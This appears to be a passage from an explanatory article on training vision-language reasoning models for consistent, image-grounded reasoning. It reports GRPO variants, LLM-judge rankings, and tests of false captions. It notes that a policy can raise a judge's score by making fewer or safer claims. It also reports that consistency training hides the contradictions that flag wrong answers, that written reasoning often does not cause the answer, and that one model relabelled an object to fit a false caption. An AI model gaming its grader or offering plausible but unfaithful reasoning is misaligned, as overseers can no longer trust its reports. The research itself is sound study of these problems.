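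The grounding score rose from 72.7% to 86.0%. GPT-5.4 did the final grading and a different model supplied the training scores, so it is less likely that the policy had merely learned what one judge rewards. However, Kancheti and colleagues report validating the judge's marking of final answers, but not its marking of claims about images. A policy can also raise the score by making fewer or safer claims.

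The untrained model reached 64.2% accuracy when it answered directly and 59.7% when asked to reason. Plain GRPO scored only one point higher than the untrained model's direct answers, and Faithful GRPO scored three points higher.

### Ranking the correct answers

Jia and colleagues use a language model, gpt-oss-20b, to read the correct answers in a group together and rank them by the quality of their reasoning. An answer gets one point for each correct answer ranked below it and half a point for each tie. The program divides the total by the number of other correct answers, subtracts the group's average, and adds the result to the usual reward of 1.

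If the judge ranks A first, B and C equal, and D last, the calculation is:

| Answer | Score before centring | Ranking reward | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

With four wrong answers in the same group of eight, the average reward is 0.5. A has an advantage of +1.79, B and C have +0.89, and each wrong answer has −0.89. D, the weakest correct solution, has an advantage of zero, so training no longer reinforces it.

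Jia and colleagues measure the effect with reliability-conditioned accuracy, which they define as accuracy minus the share of answers that are correct but inconsistent with the model's reasoning.

| Training on ViRL39K | Accuracy | Reliability-conditioned accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 47.3% |
| GRPO | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| with a model that scores each step | 49.1% | 46.8% |
| with a judge that scores each answer separately | 53.8% | 52.3% |
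| with groupwise ranking | 55.9% | 54.7% |

Ordinary GRPO gained almost nothing by the stricter measure. Its score peaked at about 51% after 20 to 30 steps, then fell as contradictions became more common. The step scorer didn't help, even though it took the image as input. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the policy's outputs becoming less like the text the scorer was trained on.

Ranking the answers also gave more stable rewards than scoring them separately. When the judge evaluated the same answers four times, the average variance of the reward was 0.016 with ranking and 0.026 with separate scores. Part of this difference may arise because the ranking rule always gives wrong answers a reward of zero.

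The ranking judge never receives the image, so its ranking depends on whether the text is coherent. A solution that misreads a diagram can rank first if its reasoning is coherent and ends in the correct answer. The consistency judge has a related problem when the options appear only in the image. It can't match a letter to the value in the reasoning, so it may report a contradiction that isn't there.

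### Misleading captions and false starts

Zhao and colleagues tested whether false text can override the image in five reasoning models based on the 7B Qwen2.5-VL, including Video-R1, Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker. In one test, they added a false caption. For example, a question about the number of chairs might come with the caption "This is an image with five chairs" when the image shows fewer. In another test, they put the false statement at the start of the model's own reasoning and let the model continue.

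Both changes greatly reduced accuracy. Adding an expression of doubt, such as "But I might be wrong", recovered some of the loss. Adding the same doubt to a correct caption lowered accuracy, so the models were responding to the tone of the text as well as its content. Offering the option "I'm not sure" didn't help. With a false caption, the models chose it for only 0.3% to 9.9% of questions on average, and their average accuracy fell by another 0.4 to 3.6 points.

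Consistency and robustness can conflict. When a model's reasoning begins with a false statement, following it to a wrong answer is consistent, but ignoring it and answering correctly often isn't. The models that best resisted these false statements were also the most inconsistent, even on unaltered questions. Three language models agreed on 89% to 94% of the consistency verdicts, so the pattern doesn't depend on one judge.

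Commercial models, including o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost less accuracy and were more consistent. The comparison isn't exact, because Zhao and colleagues could only instruct these models to begin with the false reasoning. One commercial model still relabelled a cooler as a "bucket" to make the image fit a false caption.

Training on misleading text during GRPO brought accuracy with false captions close to accuracy without them. In this training, 40% of the questions came with an added caption or opening, half of them true and half false, so that the model couldn't learn to distrust all added text. False openings remained harder to resist, and the model's reasoning and answers still became less consistent with each other. Rewarding consistency reversed this, but combining that reward with the misleading examples made training unstable and brought limited gains in robustness.

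### Reading the reasoning as a check

A contradiction between the reasoning and the answer is a useful sign that the answer may be wrong. Jia and colleagues' figures imply that, after ordinary GRPO, answers that contradict their reasoning are correct about 32% of the time, compared with 59% for other answers. Rejecting every contradictory output would catch 28% of the wrong answers.

Training for consistency removes most of the contradictions that signal a wrong answer, but most of the errors remain. After groupwise ranking, 44% of answers are wrong, and only about 4% of those contradict their reasoning. Outputs whose reasoning matches the answer are correct 56% of the time, no better than consistent outputs from ordinary GRPO. A reader who learned to trust coherent reasoning from one model could therefore trust the other too much.

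Agreement between the reasoning and the answer also doesn't show that the reasoning produced the answer, a distinction Zhao and colleagues make. In one test, they replaced the models' reasoning with a line saying that the final answer should follow. Across 25 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy never fell by more than 2.3 points, and in two cases it rose by more than five. The models could usually answer these mostly spatial questions without the written steps.

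The claims about the image need to be checked separately. Even after training with Faithful GRPO, the judge marked about one in seven of them wrong. If errors were independent, a solution with five such claims would have a 47% chance of getting them all right. Someone checking a count of red cars should find each car in the photograph, because the model could give a correct total and a tidy explanation without having located them.
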